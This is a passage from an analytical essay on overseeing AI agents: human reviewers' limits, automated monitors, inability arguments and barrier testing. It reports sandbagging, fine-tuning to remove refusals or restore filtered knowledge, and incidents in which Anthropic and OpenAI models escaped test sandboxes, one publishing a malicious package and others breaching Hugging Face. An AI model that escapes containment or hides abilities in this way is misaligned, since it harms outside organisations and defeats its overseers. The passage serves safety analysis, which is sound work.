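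The controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Operators who then have to take over are out of practice and lack a feel for the current state of the process. In manually controlled plants, she noted, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

An AI agent's log usually shows more activity than a quiet display, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly. But a reviewer who reads hundreds of the invoice agent's correct payments for each false one is also waiting for a rare event. Manheim and Homewood warn that a person who merely approves a decision the system has already made can give an automated process a "veneer" of human oversight.

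### Thirty-six programmers and one coding agent

People may also accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well 36 people with at least basic Python skills caught an AI coding agent's mistakes. Each person completed six short programming tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In another two it had a visible fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect that passed them. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

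Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had made an effort, and the researchers traced where it failed:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
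| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects by less direct routes. The most common failure was checking something irrelevant. One task, for example, was to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In five cases, participants saw the revealing result but misread it.

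Participants who were more skilled in the underlying work tended to do better. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their first results, so people may learn to monitor better. But a visible fault seems to have made them more careful only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible fault, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call it suggestive.

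The 39% figure is not a reliable general rate for human monitors. It ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, the researchers planted the defects, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the stakes felt low. But a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, far more than a reviewer of a good agent would meet, and rarer faults are probably harder to catch. Evidence from ordinary work is scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) observes that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks.

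### Overseers out of practice

Skilled programmers would lose some of their advantage if working with agents eroded their skill. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that it does, and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies in which people who rely on AI lose practice, think less critically and become less vigilant. Much of this evidence concerns people who use AI, for instance to write essays, rather than supervise it, but the user of an agent is often also its only supervisor.

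Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor monitoring could make an AI system worse. Developers often train and evaluate systems on people's approval. A tired reviewer approves a confident, easily skimmed plan more readily than one that lists its uncertainties. If developers count those approvals as successes, training will favour plans that discourage scrutiny, making faults even harder for the next reviewer to spot. This potential feedback loop is plausible, but they have not measured it.

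Proposed remedies include regular practice without AI, rotating staff between tasks, and planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still alert. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the computer. A company can follow both recommendations if it plants errors rarely and tells reviewers afterwards which errors were planted. If an invoice clerk misses a planted bill, the company learns that the clerk would probably have missed a real error too.

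Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes a series of actions that the person has to follow and authorise. They also argue that agents are improving faster than people can adjust.

### Thirty thousand agents

Even tireless reviewers would run out of time. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once on its most-used internal research platform. If, for illustration, each agent took one action a minute that deserved review, and a person needed 30 seconds to review it, 15,000 people would have to be at work at any moment. If the agents ran around the clock and each reviewer worked 40 of the week's 168 hours, the company would have to employ 63,000 reviewers.

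| Share of actions that people review | Reviewers at work at any moment | Reviewers employed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 15,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 150 | 630 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 15 | 63 |

Thirty seconds is probably too short to catch a subtle problem. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, people who fixed a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it.

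Only the bottom rows of the table are realistic, and they require software to choose what people review. On the same assumptions, the agents take 43.2 million actions a day. Suppose that 100 of these are harmful and that the software flags one action in 1,000, including 90 of the harmful ones. Reviewers then face 43,200 flags a day, of which one in 480 is harmful. At two flags a minute, each reviewer sees a harmful action about once every four hours, which is rare enough for attention to wander, as Bainbridge described. The programmers fixed 39% of the silent defects. If reviewers recognised the same share of the flagged harmful actions, they would catch about 35 of the 100.

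Whether 35 is a good result depends on the harm. It would be worth having for double payments, but the other 65 would matter more for intrusions into other companies' computers.

### Software as the monitor

People who defend monitoring reply that software can do much more of it. Software doesn't tire, it can check every action, and it can stop a clear violation without waiting for a person. Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend automating the checks that require no judgement, which would leave people more time for the rest.

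Judging whether an agent has done its work properly is harder. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that developers have used language models to verify the steps of a workflow, but that it is still hard to build workflows that verify themselves effectively. Some monitors read a model's reasoning, and OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for this.

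Yampolskiy sees a paradox in monitoring an advanced AI system, because a monitor that fully understands the system may have to be more intelligent than it, and would then need to be monitored itself. He thinks advanced agents can monitor simpler ones but not the reverse.

That claim is too strong for monitors with a narrow job, which can catch a fault without understanding the system that produced it. An alarm on the total that the invoice agent has paid is far simpler than the agent, and it still works as long as the agent can't alter the alarm or its data. Yampolskiy quotes several proposals of this kind from the researcher Alexey Turchin. One is a fairly simple neural network, protected from the main system, that watches for changes in the patterns of its data. Another is to give two copies of an AI the same goal in slightly different words and shut both down if their plans differ radically.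 Neither would detect every danger, and two copies with the same flaw might produce the same bad plan.

### The cost to privacy

The more a monitor records, the more it can reveal about people who have done nothing wrong. An agent that manages someone's diary may have access to their contacts, messages and appointments, and a full log of its work duplicates all three. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, note that keeping an agent consistent across many uses will probably require recording and comparing its interactions, which creates surveillance risks. Yampolskiy adds that building systems to protect users' anonymity makes those systems harder to monitor.

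Monitoring the reviewers has a similar drawback. A company can measure how long they spend on each decision and how often they disagree with the agent, and a fall in either may mean they are paying less attention. In their 2026 paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend such measures but acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who know this might linger over easy decisions to look careful, which would make the time they spend a poor measure of their attention.

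Restrictions often need less personal information than monitoring does. A cap on payments requires only the payment amount and a running total, while a monitor that looks for suspicious emails has to read people's emails. Where a restriction would prevent the same harm, privacy is a reason to prefer it.

### Restricting further, or not building

Mitchell and colleagues' 2025 paper draws the most restrictive conclusion, that developers should not build fully autonomous agents at all. It defines these as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and places them at the top of a five-level scale. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths. At the third, it decides how to use a tool, and at the fourth, it plans and repeats steps with tools that people have given it. The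 invoice agent is at the fourth level because the company still decides which functions exist.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows with each level of control that people give up. They collected claims about agents from research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, sorted them under values such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and judged how greater autonomy would affect each value. They found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control. Their method organises the risks well, but it doesn't measure how often harm occurs at each level. The boundary of full autonomy is also unclear. A coding agent in a sealed sandbox is at the top of their scale because it writes and runs its own code, yet it remains within constraints that people have set.

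Supporters of full autonomy say that it could help researchers understand human intelligence, or that a fully autonomous general intelligence could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too.

Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The example is a good argument for keeping people in control, but it also counts against the view that human monitoring can't be relied on, because the monitors succeeded. They had an alarm too obvious to miss and a second source of information to check it against, while a reviewer facing a silent defect has neither.

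Adding restrictions doesn't remove the need for monitoring, because people have to know which restrictions to add. OpenAI learned of the hole in its test model's sandbox through monitoring, and could then design a better safeguard. A developer that stopped monitoring because monitors miss some problems would also stop learning about the ones they catch, and a broken restriction could go unfixed for longer.

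Bainbridge's rule, which is narrower than a ban on full autonomy, covers processes that can fail within seconds, too fast for a person to respond. Such a process needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the process. The invoice agent passes this test if it pays from a prepaid account, which stops the losses automatically. An agent that could shut down a city's electricity would fail it unless its designers had a safeguard as fast as the agent.

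## Whether the absence of a dangerous capability can be shown

If an AI agent could not shut down a city's electricity, whatever it tried, no one would need to watch for the attempt or build a fast safeguard against it. There would be no harm to correct, and the agent's aims would not matter. Most people who disagree about monitoring could agree on this, so much of their dispute depends on whether developers can show that a system lacks an ability.

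Showing that an AI system lacks a dangerous capability would remove the need to monitor it for that one harm only. Nobody could show this for many everyday harms, because they take the same ability as the system's job. An invoice agent that can pay a genuine bill can also pay a false one. The company using the agent might still argue that it cannot break into a supplier's computers, since that takes skills that paying bills does not. Such arguments suit harms that are much harder to carry out than the system's ordinary work, and developers use them mainly for dangers such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks.

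### The inability argument, premise by premise

Clymer and colleagues break the argument into six claims:

1. Testers have identified the ways in which users, or the system itself, could cause the harm if nothing restricted the system.
2. They have designed proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins, so that a system that fails the tasks could not carry out those strategies.
3. The system fails the proxy tasks even after developers have trained it to do them.
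4. This training reliably brings out whatever ability the system has.
5. The system will go on failing as it learns, or as people modify it, for as long as it is in use.
6. The testers are good enough at finding harmful strategies, compared with the users and the system.

Testers need proxy tasks because it would be dangerous to ask a system to build a weapon. In one example from Clymer and colleagues, the concern is that an AI system will earn money on the internet and copy itself until it has significant resources. The proxy task is to open an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. A system that can't do this probably can't run a business either. But this inference holds only if the harmful strategy requires the proxy task or something at least as hard. For example, a system that can't complete one website's registration form might still earn money on another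 site.

A proxy can also measure the wrong thing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined a widely used multiple-choice test of biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while guessing scores 25%. Their baseline model scored about 50%, so a model that knew no biology but had learned this trick would have looked almost as knowledgeable. They dropped every question that three other models could answer without reading it, which left 868 questions.

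Developers can prove that a system has an ability by having it perform the task. Proving that it lacks one is harder, because the system may do much better with a more careful prompt, and an advanced one might deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to fine-tune the system (train it further) on examples of people doing the proxy tasks. If it still fails, it is more likely to lack the ability than to be sandbagging or badly prompted.

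They consider training on examples of this kind the best method available. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for succeeding, gives weaker evidence that a capability is absent, because a system that never happens to succeed has no reward to learn from. Training on examples can also miss a capability the system has. There may be too few examples, or the system may be able to do the task in a way that none of them covers. An advanced system might also resist the training. Clymer and colleagues say that researchers don't yet have a good understanding of when the method works, which probably makes the fourth claim the hardest to support with current science.

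The fifth claim is a prediction. A system that keeps learning might work out steps it did not know before towards making a weapon, after hundreds of conversations with biology professors. Developers can retest the system at intervals. Alternatively, they can forecast its abilities and show a margin of safety, which is the gap between what the system can do and what the harm would require. Testers need easier versions of the dangerous task, as well as the full one, to measure that gap.

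Testers don't have to think of everything, but they have to get as much out of the system as the people who might misuse it could. That requires some idea of who those people are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be. Scaffolding, the software that people build around a model to help it plan or use tools, is especially hard to predict. Someone may invent better scaffolding after release and get results from the model that its testers never saw, which is why Clymer and colleagues ask for a large safety margin.

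The prediction that the system will stay incapable and the claim that the testers are good enough both need rechecking after release. Developers can do this without monitoring the released system, by retesting a copy of the model in a laboratory and reading about new scaffolding. A company with a good inability argument can therefore avoid monitoring its agent for a particular harm, provided that somebody repeats the tests. The developer must also be able to withdraw the model if a test finds the dangerous capability, which requires keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make it up) secure.

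### Thresholds crossed in 2025 and 2026

Clymer and colleagues rated inability arguments as potentially very strong, but expected that developers would eventually be unable to use them, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) similarly thought developers could already make reasonable inability arguments, but expected them to need other arguments as systems crossed the thresholds for dangerous capabilities. There were no well-established methods for supporting those other arguments, which developers would need when the stakes were higher.

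The sample safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketch allows for a year of expected improvement in prompting and scaffolding, and for a certain amount of extra training. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to prepare a new case.

By OpenAI's assessment, its models went from below the first of two cybersecurity risk thresholds to reaching the second in about a year. The first, High, covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and the second, Critical, is more serious. In August 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reported that every model OpenAI had evaluated was "meaningfully below" High in cybersecurity. By July 2026, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), the company was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber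 refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI placed a specialised version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, between High and Critical. In September, OpenAI (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach Critical.

A developer may have to stop arguing that its system lacks a dangerous ability before anyone proves that the system has it. O'Brien and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because it "could not rule out" significant help to people seeking weapons of mass destruction. That is the right standard, since the developer has to show that the ability is absent. It also means that better safeguards become necessary as soon as the tests are inconclusive.

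A developer can rely on safeguards against one kind of harm and still argue that the model is unable to cause another. OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but judged them to be below High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached its CB-1 threshold for chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

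### What a test score can establish

An argument that a system lacks a dangerous capability needs an upper bound on what the system can do, and a test provides one only if the system fails some of it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how many hours they take a skilled person. In May 2026, it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks.

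Suppose a certain break-in would take a skilled person 160 hours. A model that completes half of the tasks that take such a person 4 hours, and almost none of the 16-hour ones, is far from managing the break-in, and testers can estimate how far. If another model completes nearly all of the 16-hour tasks and those are the longest in the test, its limit could be 20 hours or 200. Testers could add longer tasks, but a person would need four working weeks to complete a 160-hour task even once, and models may improve in the meantime.

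When every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't show whether a model nearly succeeded or never got started. In the 2025 tests by Wallace and colleagues, all the models scored zero on a set of simulated computer networks unless they received hints. The hints made the task easier, so the results with hints gave some idea of how far the models were from succeeding without them.

A single failure also doesn't show that a model lacks a capability. A model that succeeds in 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional-level security puzzles. They thought a well-resourced attacker might be able to make that many attempts in private, for example while searching published code for flaws. On a live system, the risk of being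 noticed would probably deter anyone from trying so often.

### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the practical test of inability arguments, because their developers have little else to rely on. A developer cannot monitor private copies, stop users from retraining them or removing the supplied filters, or recall the copies if it later discovers a dangerous ability.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as a determined attacker could. They assumed the attacker had machine learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not train such a model from scratch. Further training reduced the model's refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. They then trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity,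 using 264 practice challenges.

They compared both versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and did worse on the other three. On tests from SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, despite extra training on that task. The cybersecurity version scored below o3 on every test. Its training made little difference because most of its failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

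According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field, even with this training. This is a serious attempt at an inability argument, and much stronger than testing only the released version. By Clymer and colleagues' standard, though, the biology result is weaker than the cybersecurity one, because Wallace and colleagues relied on reinforcement learning there and did not try training on examples. They tried that only in cybersecurity, where it hardly helped. They acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolding simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

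OpenAI also asked whether the release would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. This comparison is useful for judging a single release, but Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could eventually reach High or Critical. For example, ten releases that each add two points to a test score add 20 points in total, even though no single developer has taken a large step.

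They also thought that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. A year later, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommends it for use on a personal computer. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates its chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower. Because an open-weight model's rating must also hold for modified copies, its value depends on how hard the testers tried to modify the model before rating it.

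### Leaving knowledge out of training

Developers might be able to prevent a model from gaining a dangerous capability by never training it on the relevant material, but merely reducing that material may not be enough. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a comparable model trained without that reduction.

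O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the material altogether. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). One model learned from the unfiltered data. For the others, a program first searched the documents for terms related to dangerous biology. The strictest filter discarded every document that contained several of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. A milder version sent the flagged documents from the final phase to a second program, which read them and kept some. The two-stage filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

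The filtered models did no better than chance on one form of the biology test, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on relevant text. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on about 300 million tokens, over ten times as much as models whose developers had added safeguards only after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles was enough to undo one of those later safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

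These results help with the problem of hidden abilities. If a few dozen steps of training bring an ability back, the model probably already had it, whereas an ability that takes thousands of steps is more likely to be new. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think that resistance to fine-tuning can support an inability argument for a closed model too.

The value of filtering an open-weight model's training data depends on how much it costs to restore the missing knowledge. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the text the model had learned from, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much. They suspect that good data would be the larger obstacle. The biology dataset they used belongs to a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language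 Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable data could undo the filter for less than $100 of computing.

Maiwald and colleagues also tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins and left their other abilities largely intact. The effect was greater in larger models. From the smallest model to the largest, performance at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins improved only 36% as much with filtering as without it, compared with 99% for other proteins. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses. Further training on the missing proteins restored the lost performance, at a cost of about $80 even for the largest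 model.

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that removing information from a model cannot by itself guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly. They base this partly on experiments on O'Brien and colleagues' models.

Developers can raise an attacker's costs further. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medical knowledge as a test case, both filtering it out and actively suppressing it during the main training. Their 1-billion-parameter model then needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have after filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but from a low starting point. If the same factor applied to a cost of $100, an attacker would pay $2,000, which would put off a curious amateur but not a well-funded group.

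Filtering makes an ability more expensive to acquire, but Clymer and colleagues require the system to fail in every realistic setting. An attacker with $2,000 is realistic. Filtering is much more effective when the model runs on a company's own servers, where outsiders cannot retrain it. O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. Hacking skill is probably hard to filter out too, because so much of it is ordinary programming.

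### Inability in the model and inability in its setting

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues prepared 1,000 questions designed to be hard for non-experts to answer from memory but easy to answer with a research abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Adding a second type of safeguard after training prevented this, but none of the defences worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with supplied text. They also point out that a person who can find the text could simply read it, so the model may then add little to the danger.

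These models were unable to answer only while they lacked the text. Similarly, an invoice agent without an email tool cannot send an email, although its model could write one. Clymer and colleagues would treat the missing tool as part of a control argument, because the model could send email if somebody moved it to an unrestricted server. The agent fails the company's test whether the model lacks the ability or only the tool. To tell these cases apart, testers have to give the model the missing tools and information and see whether it still fails.

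A company may change an agent's setting for ordinary reasons. It might add a browser so that the agent can look up suppliers' addresses, or connect it to an archive of old messages that contain passwords. It might let the agent exchange messages with a supplier's agent that has its own tools. The model is unchanged, but each new tool, data source or partner could enable the agent to do something the company was relying on it being unable to do.

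The model can also change while the tools stay the same. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that AI applications often depend on a model that another company may update without notice. The invoice agent could therefore become more capable without anyone in the accounts department changing it. Lee and colleagues add that people discover a model's capabilities after training instead of specifying them in advance, so even the supplier may not know everything that has changed.

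Buhl and colleagues want every safety case to list which changes it covers and which require a new safety case. A company could keep a record of its agent's tools, data connections, partner systems and model version, and repeat the relevant tests whenever the record changes. It would need to know about every change, but it would not need to follow the agent's daily work. The developer of an open-weight model can't know about every change, because each user decides what to connect to the model. That developer can rely only on what the model itself is unable to do, and has to leave enough margin for whatever users add.

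## Whether a restriction can be relied on when nobody checks it

If only a model's environment prevents it from doing harm, safety depends on people being right about that environment. A company may think its invoice agent has no internet connection when in fact an engineer opened one during last month's update, or nobody closed the one the computer came with.

The company can check whether the restriction holds by testing the barrier instead of monitoring the agent, for example by having an engineer try to reach an outside website from the agent's computer. These tests take little time and expose no data about suppliers or staff, so people who want to stop watching an agent can still accept them. The tests may not be enough, though, if the agent is better than the engineer at finding holes in the barrier.

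### How often to test a barrier

Reliability engineers have a standard estimate of how much of the time safety equipment is out of action when it can fail without anyone noticing, such as a smoke alarm with a dead battery. Suppose the equipment fails at an average rate of λ per month and someone tests it every T months. The chance of a failure between two tests is about λT. A failure is about equally likely to come early or late in the interval, so it lasts for half the interval on average. The equipment is therefore out of action for about λT/2 of the time.

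If the barrier around the invoice agent fails 0.02 times a month, or about once in four years, yearly tests give 0.02 × 12 / 2, which is 12%. This is slightly too high, because a barrier that is already down cannot fail again. The exact share is

1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT),

which comes to 11%. With monthly tests, the barrier is down about 1% of the time.

| Time between tests | Share of time the barrier is down | Average length of a gap | Chance of at least one gap in a year |
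|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0.2% | 3 to 4 days | 21% |
| 1 month | 1% | 2 weeks | 21% |
| 3 months | 3% | 6 weeks | 21% |
| 1 year | 11% | 6 months | 21% |

If nobody ever tests the barrier, the chance that it is down keeps rising, to 21% after one year and 70% after five.

The share of time that the barrier is broken matters when the agent runs into it by accident. If the agent misreads a bill and requests €5,000 instead of €50, the chance that the cap is broken at that moment is 11% with yearly tests and 1% with monthly ones. But an agent that tries the barrier all day will find a gap soon after it opens. Its chance of getting through within a year is 21%, however often the engineer tests. More frequent tests only shorten the time it can use the gap. This helps a great deal if the agent is making a series of bad payments, but hardly at all if it leaks the customer list, because that takes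 only one message.

The estimate also assumes that the barrier works on the first day, that failures occur randomly at a steady rate, and that each test reveals any failure, which somebody repairs at once. An agent that looks for weaknesses breaks most of these assumptions. Its attempts can cause failures, so a failure rate measured with last year's model is weak evidence of the rate with this year's. It may also find a flaw that has been there from the start. The barrier will still pass its weekly test, because the engineer tests only the known ways through.

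### An open connection at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which the company's models got into the systems of real organisations from a test environment that Anthropic believed had no internet access. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a simulated computer system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, and they were told in the prompt that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the environment.

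Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest incidents, which date from April. It began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed an escape by its own models. It reviewed 141,006 runs and by the next day had found all three incidents, which involved six runs. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. A public software registry responded fastest. Its security systems removed a malicious package that one of the models had published, but the package had been available for about an hour and 15 outside systems had run it.

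In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of US Rep. Casar complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The complaint is fair, since a random sample of 1% would have had a 6% chance of including any of the six runs, and a sample of 10% would have had a 47% chance.

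The models also held the false belief about the barrier. They had read that there was no internet access, so they assumed the real systems they found were part of the exercise. One model reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Even an agent that means to behave well can do harm if its instructions describe a restriction that doesn't exist. Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that the agent has no access.

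Another of Anthropic's barriers was missing for longer. The company uses classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs, to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers were off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. A commentary on the company's disclosure, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. Sending one forbidden test request a month, the way contractors send theirs, would probably have revealed the gap within weeks without anyone reading contractors' conversations.

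### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company's agents got past a barrier that OpenAI had tested. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet. The sandboxes gave them access to one shared service, which supplied software packages. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service, used it to exchange messages and reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

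| Date in 2026 | What happened | How people responded |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet during training | An internal team notices some of this at about the same time |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert | Staff on call trace it to the test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 7 July | The agents' activity puts the shared service out of action | OpenAI finds signs of a break-in, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
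| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None until 19 July |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 to 20 July | Another security alert | OpenAI stops the test and connects its agents with the intrusion |

Learning that a barrier has failed helps only if someone acts on it. OpenAI discovered what its agents had done 55 days after the first unintended internet access, and Hugging Face had found the intrusion in its own systems by then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier events as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's security tools worked on 27 June, but people did not respond adequately to the alert, and those who led the response in July did not know the significance of what colleagues had seen in May.

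eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Meta has also revealed a case in which a model accessed a real organisation during an evaluation.

### Better isolation or better monitoring

People who trust fixed limits can read these incidents as failures of isolation. Anthropic's models got out through an open internet connection. An engineer could have checked for this before the first run by trying to reach an outside website from the test machine, and the company says that careful validation of all the internet paths would have helped. OpenAI's agents escaped through a service that they had access to for convenience. If the sandbox had contained its own copies of the software they needed, they could not have escaped that way. OpenAI has since removed the service from this research environment. On this reading, nobody would have needed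 to watch the agents if their environment had been sealed.

People who insist on monitoring reply that everyone involved had believed the environment was sealed. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the test couldn't reveal flaws nobody knew about. OpenAI learned of them from alerts, logs and the company its agents had attacked. Anthropic learned of its open connection by reviewing what its models had done.

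Each reading fits one case better. A simple test of the barrier would have found Anthropic's open connection with less time and effort than monitoring the agents. No routine test would have found the flaws in OpenAI's shared service, so someone had to notice the agents using them. But monitoring had revealed the trouble before the break-in, and OpenAI let the testing continue or resume.

OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It later replayed the recorded activity with its expanded monitoring system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates how well the system would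 have performed during the incident, because OpenAI had since used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. It also can't show whether the person who received the alert would have stopped the run, the step at which the response failed on 27 June.

A fairer test came on 20 September, after two months of work on isolation, when a model in training used a network configuration mistake to reach the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The barrier had failed again, but this time people knew within the hour. This is the best evidence in these cases for monitoring an agent as well as its barrier, though it comes from the company that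 built the monitor.

It does not show that every barrier needs such monitoring. An agent that needs no connection can run on a computer with no network hardware, which leaves far fewer flaws to find than a sandbox that has to let some traffic through. But useful agents usually need something from outside. OpenAI's technical report says the company's earlier controls balanced security against some tasks' need for browsing or software packages. The invoice agent has to reach at least the bank, so its owner cannot remove every connection and has to rely on the guard at the one that remains.

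### Testing with a capable opponent

If routine tests miss flaws because engineers look only for known ones, a company can have an AI system look for the others. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that "It is not enough to establish security guarantees and invariants once". An invariant is a property that should always hold, such as "nothing inside can reach the internet". People make mistakes when they change a system, and several harmless-looking changes over some weeks can together open a gap. OpenAI therefore recommends that organisations have AI agents constantly try to break their most important guarantees.

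By November, OpenAI was using teams of its strongest models to test its own training systems. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the models try to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. Similarly, before an evaluation starts, Anthropic asks its outside testers to have the model they are about to test examine the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape. The model should do this without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

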